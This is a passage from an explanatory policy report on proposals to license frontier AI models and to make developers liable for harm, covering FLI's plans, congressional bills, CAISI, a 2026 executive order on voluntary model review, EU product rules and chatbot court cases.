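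Korinek used the case to distinguish two problems. The first, direct control, is a company's problem of getting its AI system to do what the company wants. Amazon faced it when it found that its résumé-screening software was biased against women. The second, social control, is society's problem when a system does what the company wants but harms other people. Facebook's recommendation system was already very good at holding attention, so giving the company more control over it would not have protected the teenagers. Korinek thought that existing agencies left gaps in social control and acted mostly after harm had occurred.

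His council would have four powers:

- to monitor AI development and decide which systems it oversees, using criteria such as training compute or the number of people a system reaches
- to require impact assessments, decide what companies must report, and run its own audits and experiments
- to curtail the risks and abuses it finds, and to enforce the remedies
- to publish the lessons for consumers, workers, investors and other developers

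The assessments would vary by system. A social network might have to report on its users' mental health, the maker of a biology tool on whether someone could use it to create new pathogens, and the developer of a language model such as GPT-3 on manipulation and misinformation.

Korinek also wanted the council to fund research on direct control. FLI left this out of its agency's duties and requested it elsewhere in the paper. FLI added a duty to record AI safety incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person because of a facial recognition error.

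Where an agency already regulated a field, the council would only advise it. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would still handle self-driving car crashes. The council would step in when AI affected an unregulated field or several fields at once. Korinek imagined a social network that shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market, which the council would investigate with the securities regulator. This division works for systems with one purpose, but a general-purpose model gives medical advice, writes software and trades shares, so the council could claim a role in overseeing almost everything it does. Other agencies would probably resist.

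Korinek argued that the United States had always created expert agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, when a new technology brought new dangers. Congress created that agency in 1958, more than fifty years after the first powered flight. Although the precedent supports having an AI agency, it gives little reason to expect one soon.

### From certificates to licenses

The April paper does not propose licenses for AI models by name, though summaries often list them among its proposals. It uses the word "licensing" only for exports of chips. Korinek's four powers don't include licensing either. His council could act against a dangerous system once it found the danger, but the company could operate the system until then.

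Together, though, FLI's first three recommendations would have worked much like licensing. A developer would have needed a completed risk assessment to get large amounts of computing power and a certificate to deploy the finished system, and an agency would have had the power to enforce both rules. The main difference is that private auditors would have issued the certificates, so a developer refused by one auditor could perhaps have tried another, whereas only a public official can grant a license.

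By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute was asking for "rigorous auditing and licensing regimes" for the most powerful systems. In October, it and the youth movement Encode Justice wrote to Congress to ask for a "tiered" federal licensing regime. They wanted licenses for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

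FLI's web page describes the letter as a call for three concrete policies, but the text recommends licensing and three other measures. The first of these three, and the only one concrete enough to put in a bill, is a federal body to run the licensing system. The second is for the United States to lead international rule-making that includes China and countries that do not develop advanced AI, and that aims for binding agreements. The third is a larger role in policymaking for civil society, academics and the public, so that industry does not dominate.

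The two groups wanted this body to resemble NHTSA, which is an odd model for a licensing agency because it does not approve cars before they go on sale. American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order a recall afterwards. The groups may have been thinking of NHTSA's work after the sale, since they wanted flexible rules for both before and after deployment. FLI's comparison in May with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits a license much better.

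### Before training, before release and afterwards

FLI's May plan called for officials to check a developer at three points. Before a large training run, the developer would document its safety and security protocols and submit to an audit of them. FLI compared this to biocontainment, the precautions a laboratory must have in place before working with dangerous organisms.

Before training, there is no model to test. Officials can look at the planned amount of compute, the training data, how the computers are protected against theft, and the developer's plan for stopping if early versions show dangerous abilities. In deciding whether to license training, they are therefore judging the developer's precautions. An AI developer finds out what it has made only during or after training, unlike the biologists in FLI's comparison, who usually know which organism they are handling.

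The second check comes before release, when the developer of a system above a set level of capability would have to show that it posed no "undue risk" to individuals, communities or society, and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks and side effects. An official could grant the license, refuse it, or perhaps grant it with conditions, such as selling only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. In October, FLI and Encode Justice proposed also requiring the developer to show that the system was ethical, fair and reliable. After release, monitoring would continue for as long as the system was in use.

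FLI put the burden of proof on the developer, and this would probably matter more than any other feature of the system. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it is, and B the benefit of releasing it if it isn't. On average, release does more good than harm if

pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

Suppose a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile only if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is below 1%. If the best available evidence puts p at 5%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that release is worthwhile, officials refuse the license. If the government has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't, and the company releases a model whose expected harm is about five times its expected benefit.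 The two rules give opposite answers for every p between 1% and 50%. These numbers are invented, but tests for dangerous abilities leave so much uncertainty that many of the hard cases would fall in a range like this.

Drug companies bear the same burden. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results. The trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. They usually have three phases, each with more patients than the last, and the company then applies for approval. The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and aims to decide within ten months of accepting an ordinary new drug application. After approval, the company has to keep reporting side effects.

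Licensing AI models differs from approving drugs in several ways. Developers change their models every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The FDA can measure a drug's benefit because it approves the drug for a particular condition, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A model can also do harm before it is released, unlike an unapproved drug that nobody takes. That is a reason to license training as well as release, and drug regulation has no close equivalent to a training license.

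Slow reviews are another problem. A lead at the frontier now lasts about three months at best, so newer models would often overtake a model during a ten-month review. A review that binds every American developer would delay them all equally and would not necessarily change which of them is ahead, but it would help developers in countries without such a review.

### Congress considers an agency

The idea got its most favorable hearing in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman suggested combining licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Fox News'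 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) led with this exchange. Altman did not explain how an agency could apply such a threshold to a model that did not yet exist.

Gary Marcus, the AI critic, asked for something close to a clinical trial, in which independent scientists examine a system before its wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI, the strictest for the riskiest uses, and none for the technology itself. The government would regulate a bank's loan software, for example, but not the general-purpose model inside it. This approach suits harms such as discrimination, which occur in a particular use, but is poorly suited to help with bioweapons, because no legitimate company would sell a model for that use.

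According to the law firm Pillsbury, four senators at the hearing supported a federal AI agency: the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. But Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like those the Europeans were writing. Durbin told the hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down and had a humbling record with fast-changing technology.

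On 20 June, Lieu introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), which would have created a commission of 20 people, ten appointed by each party, with backgrounds in computer science, civil society, industry or government. They would have reviewed how federal agencies oversee AI and recommended any new structures, including whether a body for powerful general-purpose systems was feasible. The commission would have had no power to regulate. It could have asked agencies for information, but if a witness refused to testify, it could only have told Congress.

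The bill's timetable was also slow for a field that changes every few months. If it had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, the appointments could have taken until early August 2023 and the final report until August 2024. Congress would then have had to start writing a law. Lieu did not intend the commission to hold up other legislation, and the bill said so, but members who preferred to wait could have used the commission as a reason to do so. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists six Democratic and five Republican sponsors, and no action after the House sent the bill to its science committee the day it was introduced.

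### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley released in September went much further. The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

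The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with powers of their own, and report on AI's economic effects, especially on jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from gaining control of the agency.

Licensing was one of the proposal's five parts. Under the others, people could sue AI companies for harm, and the government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about their training data and their models' accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers access to data. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. Companies using AI for important decisions would have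 to tell the people affected and offer human review, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley listed programs a company must run to get a license, but not the results it must achieve. A company with an excellent testing program could find that its model helps people build weapons and still meet every listed condition. The senators also did not specify whether a company needed the license before training a model or only before releasing it. A bill would have had to settle both points. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, noted that the government would have to define key elements before it could license AI companies appropriately.

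*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, enthusiastically backed licenses for models like GPT-4 and urged lawmakers to write them into law. It assumed that developers would have to apply for and receive a license, which is a stronger requirement than registration.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. He and Hawley did not turn the framework into a licensing bill that year. Schumer, who could have put one on the Senate's schedule, was still running his forums. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that his group's May 2024 roadmap left most of the bill-writing to the committees. The committees then had about seven months before the Congress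 ended and unfinished bills expired.

The supporters of regulation also disagreed about what to license. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to cover facial recognition as well as the largest models. In 2024 four other senators, led by Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed oversight of only the very largest and most advanced models, and only for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, leaves open whether an agency or a federal coordinating body would do the work. Any of these plans would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in a House that Republicans controlled.

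Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with a bill in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation program. A developer that deployed a model without doing so would pay $1 million for every day of use. Three days of fines would equal Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation of its AI safety law. The bill is narrower than the 2023 framework, and its threshold specifies which companies it covers. Congress has not passed it.

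Lieu has since turned to more modest legislation. In April 2026 he and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that combines more than 20 proposals on matters such as AI standards, evaluation and research, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Lieu's office.

### The AI Safety Institute, later CAISI

In November 2023 the Biden administration's Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute could test developers' models with their permission but had no power to regulate the companies, so it needed no new statute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release.

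The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but the agency kept testing models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

CAISI has a weak form of the second of Korinek's four powers. It can test only models that companies hand over, and it cannot require a report. It also cannot decide which developers fall under its oversight or order a remedy. CAISI is still useful without legal powers, and companies may welcome its tests, because government specialists know things about weapons and foreign hackers that company staff don't. But the tests protect the public from a reckless developer only if that developer cooperates.

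### Federal review of new models in 2026

In May 2026 an adviser to President Trump briefly revived the idea of official approval by comparing the vetting of AI models with the approval of drugs. The administration had drafted an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, but he postponed the signing, saying that he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he worried that America would lose its technological edge.

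Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft would have allowed the government access to a model for up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the two texts, gives the final limit as 30 days and notes that Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult.

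The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work, and to set a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model." In the same period, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

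Under that framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counted as covered. It could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore get access earlier than under the 30-day review before public release that many press accounts described, since trusted partners would normally get a model before the public. A company that planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November could give officials access at the start of September.

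Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The officials can therefore find a model dangerous and ask its developer to wait, but the order does not let them require a delay. The FDA, by contrast, can use its 30 days to block a drug trial.

The order improves on a compute threshold in one respect, because a test of hacking ability can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But it covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but useless for hacking would not qualify, even though CAISI already tests for biological risks. Trump did not mention CAISI in the order and gave NIST, its parent agency, only a consulting role, though Davis Wright Tremaine expected officials to draw on its experience.

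Some lawyers doubted that the review would stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that it has "mandatory implications", because the classified tests and the review window give the government a lasting structure for examining models before release. The federal government is also a large customer, and agencies might be reluctant to buy from a developer that refused a review. In July, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) still listed as unresolved how the review would proceed, what counted as a frontier model, and whether participation was truly voluntary.

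The government also had compulsory tools, such as export controls, which it reportedly placed on Anthropic's models after the order. These controls mainly limit who abroad can use a model, and the company can still release it at home.

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported, and kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for it to be published. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

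In early December 2026 an American developer still needs no federal license to train a model or to release it in the United States.

| Scheme | What officials examine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's plan, May 2023 | Safety protocols before training, then evidence of risks and benefits before release | Refusal of approval |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer's programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | Presumably refusal of a license |
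| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Models that developers submit voluntarily | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Fines of $1 million a day |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Hacking abilities of models that developers submit voluntarily | None |

### Incumbents, open models and captured regulators

Two months after Altman's testimony, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire. Only licensed companies could build the most powerful models, he argued, so they would gain too much power, and society could lose some of the openness it had gained since the Enlightenment. He thought that defending society had to be balanced against letting society defend itself, and he wanted broad consultation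 before anyone settled on rules.

His worry about concentrated power is somewhat more plausible because OpenAI, then the leading developer, was asking for licenses. An application costs about the same for a start-up as for a giant, so it takes a larger share of the start-up's budget. FLI proposed applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, which only rich developers can build. This works as long as such models are expensive to train. If an application costs $5 million and training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $155 million, as one projection had it for 2024, the application adds 3%. At the $31 million projected for 2029, it adds 16%. Under a fixed threshold, the relative cost of applying would thus rise about fivefold in five years, which is another reason for an agency that can raise the threshold for models that have become ordinary.

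The events of 2026 show that rules can favor incumbents even without a license. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the White House framework were the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Knowing the terms of a review lets those companies prepare for it. Publishing the framework, apart from the classified tests, would remove most of this advantage. A licensing agency that had to publish its criteria would arguably be fairer to small developers than the voluntary system is.

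Licensing is harder to reconcile with open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, correct faults and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies other people hold, so FLI's requirement that systems be monitored throughout their lives would be nearly impossible to meet. FLI accepted this consequence and asked for strict limits on open publication in the same May plan.

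Howard's argument for openness is convincing for most models. When many people can study a model, more of them can find its faults and build defenses, and one person misusing it can do only limited harm. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a defender may need months to produce a vaccine while an attacker needs only one copy of the model. So there is a case for licensing only the few most powerful models. Even then, an American license would not stop a Chinese company such as DeepSeek from publishing its weights, and American developers could lose users to it without the world becoming much safer.

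Critics also fear that a regulator would be too slow and hold back useful models, or that the companies it regulates would capture it and win approval for dangerous ones. Either is possible, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture. But most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so strict rules would keep many of them out of the agency and slow its decisions. Korinek recognized the shortage of talent and hoped that leading experts would join because of what was at stake. Some probably would, though he was writing before ChatGPT, when AI companies had far less money to keep them.

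Korinek later supported stronger rules for the largest developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) called for strong oversight, transparent reporting requirements and effective risk management of the most advanced systems. Korinek had earlier responded to the charge that regulation holds back progress by arguing that clear rules can speed it up, because companies know what to expect and do not have to match the least careful competitor. The point about competitors holds only if the rules bind everyone, because under a voluntary review, a developer that declines can release its model up to 30 days sooner than one that takes part.

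Doing without an agency does not prevent capture either. In May 2026, a 90-day review was cut to 30 days within twelve days, after some reported telephone calls, and no official had to explain the change. A licensing agency would face the same pressure, but it would normally have to give reasons for its decisions, and a court could review them.

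## Liability for harm caused by AI

Courts can put pressure on AI companies by making them pay for the damage they cause, which doesn't require a new agency. In its April 2023 paper, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked governments to hold developers of general-purpose AI "strictly liable" for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. The same rule would apply to systems likely to serve "critical functions", which FLI defined as any that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. Software that screens job applicants or runs a power grid would qualify.

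FLI also wanted "joint and several" liability for developers and deployers, the companies that put a model into use, whenever the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorized the use. It expected fault to be hard to establish under ordinary law, because AI systems can change after sale and be used in settings nobody planned for. If a chatbot that can book flights and order food causes harm, the fault may lie with its developer, its deployer or its user.

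### Negligence and strict liability

American accident law is mostly based on negligence, which requires a victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. For example, a company that blasts rock has to pay for a neighbor's cracked wall even if it was careful.

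Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. A strictly liable developer can expect to pay

without the precaution: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

with the precaution: $2 million + 0.005 × $1 billion = $7 million

so it takes the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes it owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway, and its total cost is $2 million. A developer that skips it pays only if a victim can prove the omission. If the probability of that is d, skipping costs d × $10 million on average, and the precaution is worth buying only if d is above 20%. If no court could detect the omission, the developer saves $2 million by leaving out something that would have spared other people $5 million in expected harm.

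An AI developer's omissions are probably hard to detect, because the evidence about training and testing is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) made this its main argument for a model strict liability bill, writing that victims "can't prove what they can't see". Audits and published test results would make omissions easier to detect, so the case for strict liability is weaker where outsiders can already inspect developers.

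FLI's April paper was less clear about the difference. It argued that a liability law should make companies pay for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. Under strict liability, even a diligent developer pays for the harm that remains, which in the example is an expected $5 million. This gives developers a reason to hold back models that are dangerous even with every sensible precaution. But a developer that pays for all of a model's harm and earns only part of its benefit may also hold back models that would do more good than harm.

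In its June 2024 reply to the Senate roadmap, the Future of Life Institute narrowed its proposal, applying strict liability only to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP, or equally capable ones. For models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved it had taken reasonable care. Specialized systems, such as software for screening job applicants, would stay under the rules of their own field.

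The legal basis was the existing category of "abnormally dangerous" activities. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful, and if it is not in common use. FLI's example was a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but could be enormous. FLI argued that the risk from AI was foreseeable because AI executives had themselves warned of catastrophe, and that only a handful of companies could train such models. A court might accept that training is rare but find that using the finished models is common, and most harm would come from their use.

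### When one defendant can't pay

In a hypothetical case, a start-up builds a financial advice service on a developer's model, and the service ruins some of its clients. A court awards them $10 million and finds the start-up 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The start-up is insolvent. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would pay $3 million and the clients would lose the other $7 million. Under joint and several liability, the clients can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can then claim $7 million from the start-up, but the start-up has no money to pay it.

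The developer pays more than three times its share, which looks harsh. FLI argued in 2024 that the developer knows who did what in the supply chain, whereas a victim could hardly find out. The developer also chose to do business with the start-up and could have required it to carry insurance, whereas the clients had no such power. This second argument works only if the developer agreed to the use. FLI never explained what implicit authorization meant, and a developer that sells access to anyone with a credit card has arguably authorized everything its terms don't forbid.

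The rule also works in the other direction. If the developer fails, a small deployer may have to pay for the developer's mistakes.

### Section 230 and the proposals of 2023

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of what other people post. In 2023 it was unclear whether the law covered chatbots, because the user supplies the prompt but the model composes the answer. FLI later cited scholars who thought a chatbot was more likely to be protected when it retrieves what others wrote, as a search engine does, than when it writes something new. According to Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023), legal experts and lawmakers had already questioned whether AI-created works would qualify for immunity.

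On 14 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced *S. 1993* (2023), a short bill that would have denied immunity under the Communications Decency Act in any civil or criminal case where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023) explains that the bill would have ended most of this immunity, but companies would have kept their protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill created no new right to sue, so a parent whose child a chatbot had harmed would still have had to prove negligence or meet some other existing test.

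The bill's weak point was the word "involves", because a social network that used generative AI to translate a user's defamatory post might have lost its immunity for the post, even if the translation was perfect. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes how a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity warned of a threat to "freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation". On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) records that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected.

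FLI had not mentioned Section 230 in its April paper, so there is little reason to credit FLI with the bill. In 2024 it made a narrower suggestion, that Congress define the operator of a generative system as the provider of the system's output. This would not change platforms' immunity for users' posts.

The framework that the two senators published in September 2023 covered more than immunity. Senator Blumenthal's office proposed letting both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies whose models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. The senators did not choose between negligence and strict liability. They also wanted Congress to ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated election interference.

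President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set no liability rule, and could not have set one. State courts and legislatures make most American accident law, and Congress can override them by statute. No statute let Biden give people a new right to sue or change what plaintiffs must prove. At most, the order could affect liability indirectly, since a court deciding what counts as reasonable care may consider the safety guidance that agencies wrote under it.

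### Competing bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley in September 2025, is the bill in Congress closest to FLI's proposal. Durbin had previewed it at a hearing where three parents testified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

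Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable for harm caused by a defect, even if it had taken "all possible care". But the victim would have to prove the defect, whereas FLI's 2023 proposal would require only that the system had caused the harm. In a dispute over design, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is difficult without access to the developer's records. The bill eases this burden by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

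The bill would not help the clients in the start-up example. If both companies were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability usually makes each party liable for the whole harm, but this wording probably means the developer owes only $3 million. The bill can make the deployer pay in the developer's place when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, which is the reverse of what FLI's example requires.

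Bexis (2025), on a blog about product liability law, objected that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths although no court had yet decided liability in such cases. The objection is fair, though Congress often makes rules before courts have settled who was to blame. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. According to PolicyRisk, two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, became cosponsors in March 2026, but the bill has not left committee.

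Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, took the opposite approach in June 2025 with the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill would make a developer immune from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client and the system makes an error. Reckless developers would not be immune. In return for immunity, the developer would have to publish the system's test results, limitations and governing instructions, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious fault.

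Like Lummis, FLI had wanted professionals to be liable for the AI they rely on, but it wanted developers to be liable too. Lummis's arrangement suits a doctor who can check an AI's reading of an X-ray against her own. It works much less well when no professional could spot the error, because the developer is best able to prevent it but would have the least reason to. The bill has no cosponsors and has seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

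Several proposals in 2026 combined new duties with limits on state law, known as preemption. Preemption matters for liability because victims now rely mainly on state law, and a broad enough federal statute could remove their claims without replacing them. Lummis would override state claims that conflict with the immunity she proposes, while Durbin and Hawley would let states keep stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would also override some state AI rules but might leave states' general consumer protection law largely intact. The Fulcrum summarizes a federal policy framework that advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible for other people's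 misuse.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June relied on audits and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Penalties can deter a company, but the money normally goes to the government, not the victim. In October, Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

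Hacking by AI agents has prompted a more specific bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that cover company liability, which President Trump could veto, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

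FLI has drafted a product liability bill for state legislatures that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). According to FLI's summary of the bill, a company could not escape liability by arguing that a model "acted on its own", or use contracts to shift its liability onto smaller businesses (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The AI LEAD Act already had a similar rule on contracts, so if there was any borrowing on that point, FLI borrowed from the senators.

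### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove negligence, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved a fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

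The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Victims can claim for death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Unlike FLI's proposal, which included harm to people's rights, the directive does not cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by biased software must rely on other laws.

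The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and no court has yet decided a case under them.

| Proposal or law | What a victim must prove against the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's proposal, 2023 | The system caused the harm | Not adopted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal Section 230 bill, 2023 | Whatever existing law requires | Blocked in December 2023 |
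| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | In committee |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Recklessness or worse, if a professional used the system and the developer met the conditions | In committee |
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | A defect, which a court may presume | About to apply |

### Chatbots in court

Without new statutes, judges have had to apply existing law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was an early ruling on whether a company can avoid liability by blaming its AI system, though it involved a deployer rather than a developer and only a few hundred dollars.

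The most important American ruling so far concerns Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint was about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She did not decide whether Character.AI was liable, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict.

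In the same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia court dismissed a defamation suit against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had invented an accusation that he embezzled money. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up statements about people. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, however much care it took. FLI wanted strict liability for AI harm in general, and the ruling suggests that this will require legislation.

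### Causation, bankruptcy and insurance

Under strict liability, victims must still prove that the AI system caused the harm. If a man makes a poison with help from a chatbot and two textbooks, the developer will argue that he would have made it without the chatbot. Causation is also hard to prove in cases of suicide, which usually has several causes. Legislators can require developers to keep records and hand them over, or can shift the burden of proof to developers, as the European Union has done, although some developers would then pay for harm they did not cause.

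Causation is even harder to prove under negligence than under strict liability. A victim normally has to show a probability above 50% that care would have prevented the harm. The $2 million precaution halves the risk, so it would have prevented only half of the accidents that happen without it. At exactly 50%, the victim loses, even if everybody knows what the developer left out. This is a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, though the difficulty of proving causation limits both.

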